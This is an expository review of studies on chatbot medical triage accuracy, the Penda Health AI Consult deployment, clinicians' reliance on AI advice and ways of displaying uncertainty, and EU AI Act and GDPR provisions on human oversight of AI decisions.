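In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They varied whether the message kept its original structure or read like one a patient would write, and whether the model answered with a letter or in its own words. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

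| Message | Answer | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

These results don't support the idea that natural conversation fixes the problem. Patient-style messages with free-text answers had the worst scores in both columns. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9.2 percentage points lower overall than with the original prompt, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 7.5 points lower, while three of the other models barely changed. The best overall result came from a patient-style message that required a letter as the answer, a constraint that critics of the original study had blamed.

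By contrast, in an earlier experiment by the same team, with a separate set of 17 scenarios, natural messages raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural interaction improves triage, but withdrew that as a general claim after the larger replication.

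Every answer counted in the 50% under-triage rate was scored as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". But these answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, within hours, and to go to the emergency department under stated conditions. The original scale has no level for this advice, and the graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they chose the nearest lower level.

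Of the 720 patient-style free-text answers, 60% made their advice to seek more urgent care conditional on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading. Of the 48 answers to emergency vignettes, 34 did this. Overall, 37% of answers asked the patient at least one direct question. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search. The answers may be sensible first replies in a conversation, but a single-turn test can't show how the model would respond once the patient gave the missing information.

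Fraile Navarro and colleagues go too far when they write that the clinical content of the advice stayed the same while the score changed. Each format produced a new answer, and a model may recommend something different when it has to choose a lettered option. They acknowledge this possibility elsewhere in the paper.

Format also can't explain all of the original result. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with findings to the emergency department in all 12 responses. Given the same prompt, ChatGPT Health had recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and it under-triaged 13 of the 16 variants of that vignette. According to the Mount Sinai researchers' log, it was running on a version of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. The replication is therefore good evidence against a general claim that AI triage misses half of emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT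 Health triaged safely at launch.

The asthma vignette without findings remained a problem in every format, with at most 4 of 12 responses recommending the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases ChatGPT Health under-triaged. But the doctor who audited the replication, who has worked in emergency departments, didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible answer here. Three doctors set the original standard and only one audited the replication, so the audit doesn't settle who is right. Still, the disagreement means that some of the measured errors depend on where doctors set the threshold.

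### Later models and other conditions

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested more recent models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Over-triage ranged from 5.3% to 7.3%. Under-triage was higher in the 50 high-risk cases, at 8%, 16% and 22% respectively, but ChatGPT's rate was still far below the one that made headlines.

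In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models generally recognised emergencies but more often confused home care with a routine appointment. Half of the vignettes were emergencies, so a system that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50%.

A model's stated confidence gives little warning of triage errors. ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

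None of these tests compares the chatbots with what patients would otherwise do, such as search the web or ask a relative. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the physician Robert Wachter argues the chatbots' advice is substantially better than nothing. Mount Sinai's researchers advise people with chest pain or shortness of breath to seek medical care directly instead of relying solely on a chatbot. This advice sets a very low referral threshold for a few symptoms, and it works even if the chatbot estimates probabilities poorly.

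### A safety alert in Kenyan clinics

If software alerted a clinician whenever the chance of a serious mistake passed 5%, up to 19 in 20 alerts could be false alarms. The referral calculation assumes that each unneeded referral does the same amount of harm, but each false alarm may also make the clinician less likely to read the next alert, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried to limit this with a system called AI Consult. Its staff are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to ask a language model for feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs by itself:

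1. When the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o.
2. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
3. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red means a safety problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
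4. The clinician makes the decision in every case.

The developers needed several attempts to get the timing right. When the check ran only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The developers set the thresholds mostly by including examples of each colour in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs continued to trigger a red alert, but the developers relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history. Early versions had raised so many alerts that clinicians would have had to drastically change how they wrote notes to act on them all.

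In a study of 39,849 visits, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. That is roughly one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In the group with the tool, 3.8% of patients later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

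The researchers worked mainly for Penda and OpenAI, and the reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down. A tool that prompts clinicians to complete their notes can therefore make care look better than it was. The share of visits that started with a red result fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, but they may have been learning to give better care, to write fuller notes, or both. Even at 35%, the most intrusive alert was still common.

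In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in their notes.

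The trial therefore neither proves nor rules out a benefit to patients. With so few treatment failures, detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients, epocrates reports. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since they judged over 90% of the advice to be sound, most of the unjustified choices were probably cases where clinicians did not fully follow good advice.

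Clinicians override most alerts from older decision-support systems. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2018 that clinicians at an American teaching hospital overrode about 73% of medication alerts, and that about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. In a 2024 pooled analysis by Felisberto and colleagues, the override rate for drug-interaction warnings was about 90%. These systems usually apply fixed rules, so they may warn about a drug combination that the patient has taken safely for years.

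An override rate alone can't show whether an alert is useful. If 10 of 100 alerts are real, a clinician who dismisses only the 90 false alarms has a 90% override rate and makes every decision correctly. A clinician who dismisses 90 at random has the same rate but misses about nine of the ten real problems. It matters more whether the overrides are appropriate, and by that measure clinicians at both the American hospital and Penda disregarded many good warnings. Penda's red alerts had a much lower rate of outright rejection, but partial compliance makes a direct comparison difficult, and forcing clinicians to click on a pop-up doesn't ensure that they consider the warning.

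### The decline of the disclaimer

General disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' medical answers. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. They searched the answers for statements that the system was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. For text questions, the share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% among 2022 models to 0.97% among 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

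The researchers want disclaimers restored, but adapted to each answer. Adapting them matters more than increasing their number. A disclaimer that appears under every answer is as common under good advice as under bad, so it can't help a reader judge a particular answer, though it may still remind a new user what kind of system is answering. A specific disclaimer, such as "I can't tell reflux from a heart attack without a heart tracing", gives the patient the reason for the doubt and a way to resolve it.

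The disclaimer count also doesn't measure caution as a whole. An answer without a disclaimer can still advise the patient to go to hospital or list warning signs, as most of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication did.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. The comparison here uses OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 and Anthropic's constitution of January 2026.

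| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | Mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
| Clarifying questions | Usually attempt an answer and state what would improve it; ask first if a wrong assumption would be costly | Interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally; on long tasks, find ways to put questions to people without stopping all work |
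| Needless caveats | Avoid burying an answer in qualifications | Counts needless caveats among the failings of an over-cautious model |
| Medical matters | Give information, state its limits and suggest a professional where appropriate | Give frank advice suited to the person, and always point to emergency services when life is at risk |

OpenAI's rule for expressing doubt is similar to the value of information, since both depend on whether a fact could change a decision. OpenAI also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But the ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so it can't produce a threshold. For example, it can't determine whether a 10% chance of a heart attack justifies sending someone to hospital.

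The Model Spec also favours ordinary words over percentages unless the user asks for numbers. Words read more naturally, but people differ widely in how they understand terms such as "common".

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and less on worked examples than OpenAI does. It treats excessive caution as harmful and objects to advice that mainly protects the adviser. OpenAI also discourages hedging but gives disclaimers a more explicit role in answers to medical questions. Neither company sets a numerical limit for missed emergencies or unnecessary referrals in these documents.

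The measurements only partly match these stated intentions. Disclaimers have declined, as both companies' aims would suggest, but the decline began before either document existed, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test its cause. In the replication, Gemini 3 Flash asked the patient a question in 52% of its free-text answers and Claude Opus in 17%. Nobody has established the right rate, so the lower figure isn't a breach of Anthropic's guidance.

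Results for emergencies are easier to judge. Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of each of the two emergency vignettes without findings, using the original forced-letter prompt. Claude recommended the emergency department in 7 of 16 responses for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, and its answers varied most when family or friends had played down the symptoms. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time. The original study's doctors judged that these patients' lives were at risk. If they were right, Claude's answers fell short of Anthropic's stated aim, at least in this artificial format.

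A short instruction from a product's builder may matter as much as the model developer's general rules. In another run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to consider how serious the condition might be separately from how soon someone needed to see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level in 90.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88.3%, the two highest scores in the study.

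## How people respond to uncertain and cautious advice

People can err by following a decision-support system's bad advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting its good advice (under-reliance). The doctors who edited g-AMIE's notes under-relied on it, making its diagnoses worse more often than better. Much of the disregard for Penda's red alerts is also under-reliance. Automation bias leads to over-reliance.

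### Measuring reliance

Researchers can't detect either error from how often a person agrees with the system, because the two may have reached the same answer independently. They therefore often ask people to answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. In an invented example, a doctor does this for 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and at first disagrees with the system in 40.

| | Doctor switched | Doctor kept the first answer |
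|---|---|---|
| System right (25 cases) | 20 | 5 |
| Doctor right (15 cases) | 6 | 9 |

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives the usual definitions of reliance. Relative positive AI reliance is how often the doctor switched to the system's answer when it was right, which is 80% (20/25) in this example. Relative positive self-reliance is how often the doctor kept a correct answer when the system was wrong, which is 60% (9/15). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts the errors instead, so under-reliance is 20% and over-reliance is 40%.

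After seeing the advice, the doctor is right in 29 of the 40 disagreements (72.5%). Always switching would have made the doctor right in 62.5% of them and never switching in 37.5%, so this doctor has some ability to tell good advice from bad. The switch rate alone (26 of 40, or 65%) doesn't measure this ability, because a doctor who switched at random in 65% of cases would be right only about 54% of the time.

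Campagner et al. (2026) measured how appropriately clinicians relied on AI in four medical studies, covering 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but how appropriate their reliance was varied. Studies are hard to compare because *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists more than a dozen objective measures in use.

All the measures in the example score reliance in hindsight. Following a system that is right 90% of the time is sensible when the doctor has no evidence against its answer, but one time in ten that choice will count as over-reliance. The measures also give a missed heart attack the same weight as an unneeded referral.

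### Physicians and a meaningless classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice from their patients' outcomes that an AI classification was wrong. They recruited participants through an online survey platform, relied on participants' own reports that they were physicians, and analysed answers from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. The disease, drug and patients were fictitious.

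Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. Recovery did not depend on the label. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

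At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Experiment 1, high sensitivity | Experiment 1, low sensitivity | Experiment 2, high sensitivity | Experiment 2, low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
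| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of the first group got the drug. To spot the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other.

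Even that comparison would have been noisy. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so chance could easily make the two recovery rates differ by 15 percentage points. A physician who initially trusted the labels had some reason to keep trusting them. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the system had been validated.

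The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment. On average, each physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and 70% of each group recovered. A benefit near 50 percentage points would have been obvious. The physicians may have looked at how many treated patients recovered without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. In both experiments, their ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered.

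The problem may have more to do with labels than with AI. Members of the public made the same errors in an earlier version that didn't explicitly describe the classification as AI-based. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their views of the system's reliability had no detectable effect on whom they treated. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to practice, where doctors know the patient's history and have more than two options.

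### When a diagnosis is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the patients were fictitious and that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

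Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with partly faulty advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients for whom both received sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. But every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so it's not possible to tell from the trial whether those with faulty advice did worse than they would have without it.

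Specialists can be just as vulnerable to wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

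| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Radiologists might behave differently when they expect a second reader to catch mistakes, or when they know that a patient is waiting for the result.

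### Ways of showing doubt

People may follow wrong advice because it looks as certain as right advice, so showing the system's doubt should help. In an early test of verbal hedges, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 members of the public to answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Hedges can only help if they appear in answers that are likely to be wrong, and the models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged in only a quarter of their wrong answers.

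Later experiments with numerical confidence have had conflicting results. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, and well-calibrated confidence scores raised their accuracy by 20%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used puzzles. Its participants solved 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI, but adding probabilities, heatmaps or explanations to the AI's answer made no significant difference. The difficulty of the puzzles may be part of the reason, because people who can solve only a quarter of them alone will often have no good answer of their own when a display shows that the AI may be wrong. A doctor who could make the diagnosis unaided could make better use of such a warning.

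Colours are easier to read than numbers, but they hide differences between options of the same colour. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared the two in a study of 104 people, about half of them students. Participants played customer-service staff at an invented Wi-Fi adapter company and chose a standard reply to each of ten emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and showed either a decimal number or a traffic light beside each. For two of the emails, it ranked the correct reply second.

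| Wrong reply, ranked first | Correct reply, ranked second | Correct choices with colours | Correct choices with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 84% | 96% |
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 88% | 66% |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light put people off the correct reply to the first email, and that for the second, people could see from two yellow lights that the choice was open, while the numbers still made one reply look better. So the effect of a colour depends on where the designers put the cut-offs, which in deployed clinical systems are often arbitrary. But this explanation rests on two emails, which may have differed in difficulty. The numbers group also did better on another email, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Over all ten emails, the two groups did almost equally well, at 91% with colours and 92% with numbers.

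**Performance on similar cases** may be more useful than either format. A system that is right for 80% of patients overall might be right for 95% of younger patients and 50% of older ones. A doctor who saw only the overall figure would have the same reason to trust the system in both groups. A system could estimate its reliability on cases like the current one with an approach inspired by LIME, which explains a single prediction by testing the model on slightly altered versions of the case.

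*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

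The trial tested the overall figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Doctors could use only the case ratings to decide which recommendations to doubt, since a benchmark score is the same for every patient. The errors may also have been easy to detect, because the researchers had planted them and other models could probably recognise them. When several models share a misconception, they could rate a wrong diagnosis favourably.

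The last option is **abstention**. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) tested how people react to it by asking 108 members of the public to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. All participants got correct suggestions for the clear phrases. For ambiguous ones such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", one group got correct suggestions, one got wrong suggestions and one got none.

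People labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. If a system's suggestions on such phrases are right with probability *q*, people's expected accuracy when it shows them is

0.76*q* + 0.42(1 − *q*),

which is above 0.69 only if *q* is more than about 79%. Few systems are likely to be that reliable on the cases they find hardest. The exact figure is uncertain, though, because the difference between correct suggestions and none was not statistically significant.

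Abstaining also didn't harm the system's reputation, as the three groups gave it similar ratings for performance, competence and trustworthiness. People were poor judges of its influence on them, and 56% of those who got wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not affected their choices. A warning is therefore unlikely to be enough if it relies on people noticing when a system has swayed them.

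### When no warning appears

A system that marks some of its answers as doubtful also changes how people read the rest. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong, and it flags 60 of those along with 90 correct ones. Of the 850 unflagged answers, 40 are wrong, or 4.7%, compared with 10% overall, so people have some reason to feel reassured when an answer isn't flagged.

But the doctor can easily trust unflagged answers too much. Suppose that without flags, the doctor checked every answer and caught 70 of 100 errors. With flags, the doctor catches all 60 flagged errors but accepts every other answer unread. Now 40 errors get through instead of 30, even though every flag was useful. To do better than before, the doctor has to catch more than 10 of the 40 unflagged errors.

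Some software marks suspicious spots on mammograms. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported that professional readers using such software were less likely to detect cancers it had failed to mark than readers working without it. The films came from past screening, so the readings did not affect any patient's care.

A more recent study shows how difficult it is to tell useful reassurance from the harmful kind. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians tested the software by reviewing outlines that an AI had drawn around diseased areas on MRI scans. When the display also showed where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time per review fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. These results don't show whether the physicians spent the time saved on the uncertain areas, which would be an improvement,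 or skimmed the areas that looked certain, where they could have missed errors.

In free text, confident wording can have the same effect as a missing flag. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) argues that a fluent answer may produce "a false resolution of uncertainty", so that the clinician feels the question is settled when it isn't. Clinicians normally become more watchful when something feels wrong. A colleague's raised eyebrow or follow-up question can prompt this, but a chatbot rarely challenges them that way. This is an opinion paper and reports no experiment.

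A missing flag is also ambiguous, like a missing symptom in a patient's record. The system may have checked the answer and found no problem, or it may have been unable to check it. Penda's software avoids part of this ambiguity by showing a green tick when the model has no concerns. But a tick is more reassuring than a blank space, so it does more harm when it is wrong. A display could instead state how often answers without a flag are wrong (4.7% in the example).

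### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people form their own view before they see the system's answer, the answer can't shape that view. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) summarises experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that delayed the AI's explanations, showed them only on request, or held them back until the person had decided. These measures could reduce over-reliance, but people liked the most effective ones least.

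Wrong advice can still mislead people who make their own decision before seeing it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases in an online experiment, first alone and then with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by about 7 when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by 37 to 60 points among the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who saw the suggestion while reading the mammogram, but the tasks were too different to attribute the difference to deciding first.

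The small gain from correct advice suggests that someone who has already committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it, which would replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. Deciding first also takes the doctor extra time in every case, including the many where the system is right.

### Explanations and questions

Designers often propose having the system explain its answers so that users can spot faulty reasoning. The results have mostly been disappointing. Fischer cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Language models can write much more persuasive explanations than earlier systems could, which seems to worsen the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when it explained its predictions,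 but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

Questions require more of the user than explanations do. For the chest-pain patient, a system that favours a diagnosis of reflux might ask, "Would you still send this patient home if they were ten years older?" or "What would you expect to see if this were a heart attack?" Fischer reports that in a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, turning explanations into questions improved people's judgment. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Li and colleagues found that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in a diabetes prediction task.

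Some forms of reflection may not help. Fischer also describes a system that showed physicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis. They liked being made to reflect, but their decisions were no more accurate. His own proposal, a separate component that questions the doctor about the main system's advice, was still a hypothesis when he described it, and he acknowledges that frequent questions could become a nuisance. Asking only when the answer could change the decision would reduce the number of questions, but the system would have to identify those cases, and it may miss them when its advice is wrong but its confidence is high.

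### Training and warnings

The doctors in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it wasn't enough to prevent this. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with research training might be more inclined to test a classification against outcomes, but their experiments didn't test this.

A specific warning may do more than general instruction. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 university students played clinicians and classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. These two statements are equivalent, but only the first draws attention to the errors. A third group received no figure. The warning made people less likely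 to adopt the AI's bias.

People also need to know how good their own judgment is. In the measurement example, the doctor should keep their first answer only when it is more likely to be right than the system's, and a doctor who overestimates that likelihood will reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that overestimating one's own competence can hinder appropriate reliance. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of matching people's self-confidence to their accuracy. People with better-calibrated confidence made better decisions with the AI and relied on it more rationally in some respects.

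The AI display that best supports a decision may not be the best one for teaching people to judge their own confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tracked the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy from the first phase of an experiment to the third. This calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among people who saw an AI's original, miscalibrated confidence figures. It went from 0.062 to 0.068 among those who saw corrected figures, and stayed at 0.067 among those who saw categories instead of numbers. The result suggests that hospital trainees could learn more about their own overconfidence from the uncorrected figures, even though a hospital that wants good decisions today would normally choose the corrected ones.

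## What the law requires of people who act on the output

Some of the measures in these experiments, such as training and warnings about error, are also legal requirements. Many of these requirements apply to the company that develops a system or the organisation that uses it, rather than to the person who makes the decision. In the chest-pain example, a software company develops the system, a clinic buys it, and a doctor reads the output and decides.

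### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main requirements apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that qualify, including credit assessment, law enforcement and the triage of emergency patients. AI in a product covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I is also high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Most software that helps doctors diagnose qualifies under Annex I, because EU law treats it as a medical device.

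The Act calls a system's developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain has none. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The new dates, in *Article 113*, are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. National Law Review lists medical devices among the Annex I products, so hospitals have almost two years before the oversight duties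 apply to most diagnostic software.

From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, it has only required them to take measures to support that understanding. A hospital could probably comply by running a course, even if the staff learned little from it.

Before anyone uses a high-risk system, its provider must supply the instructions required by Article 13. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, known circumstances that create risks, and the input data it needs. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and how to interpret the output. This information describes the system in general, and Article 13 doesn't explicitly require a confidence figure for each case or a notice that an input is missing. A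 product could therefore print "low risk" without a troponin result and perhaps still comply, provided its instructions listed troponin as a required input.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

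**While the system is in use**, Article 14 applies. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop.

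The second item requires only awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for it unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the hospital controls much of what causes over-reliance, such as workload and the order in which a doctor sees the advice. The trial in Pakistan, where faulty advice misled even trained doctors, also suggests that awareness isn't enough.

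It isn't obvious how a regulator would check compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but to find out whether doctors press it at the right times, someone would have to plant errors in the advice and count how many the doctors catch.

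For one type of system, the Act also specifies how to verify an output. When a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, identifies someone, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The Act has no such rule for diagnoses, and neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing an output. A hospital that gave a radiologist 162 cases in a day might have trouble showing that it had provided the "necessary support", but the Act doesn't define that term.

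After a decision, the deployer must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. It must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Six months is short for medicine, where a missed cancer can take longer to be discovered. Article 26 also does not require doctors to record why they followed or rejected the advice, so a log might contain the recommendation but not the doctor's reasoning.

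Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. They would therefore have to tell patients about an emergency triage system listed there. This rule wouldn't require a doctor to mention diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of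 view and contest the decision.

Health data get extra protection. A solely automated decision can use them only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. If Utah's chatbot renewed prescriptions in the EU without a doctor's review, it would probably need one or the other.

Article 22 can apply to decision support even when a person makes the final decision, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score can itself be the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held. It gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied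 information and that its customers made the decisions.

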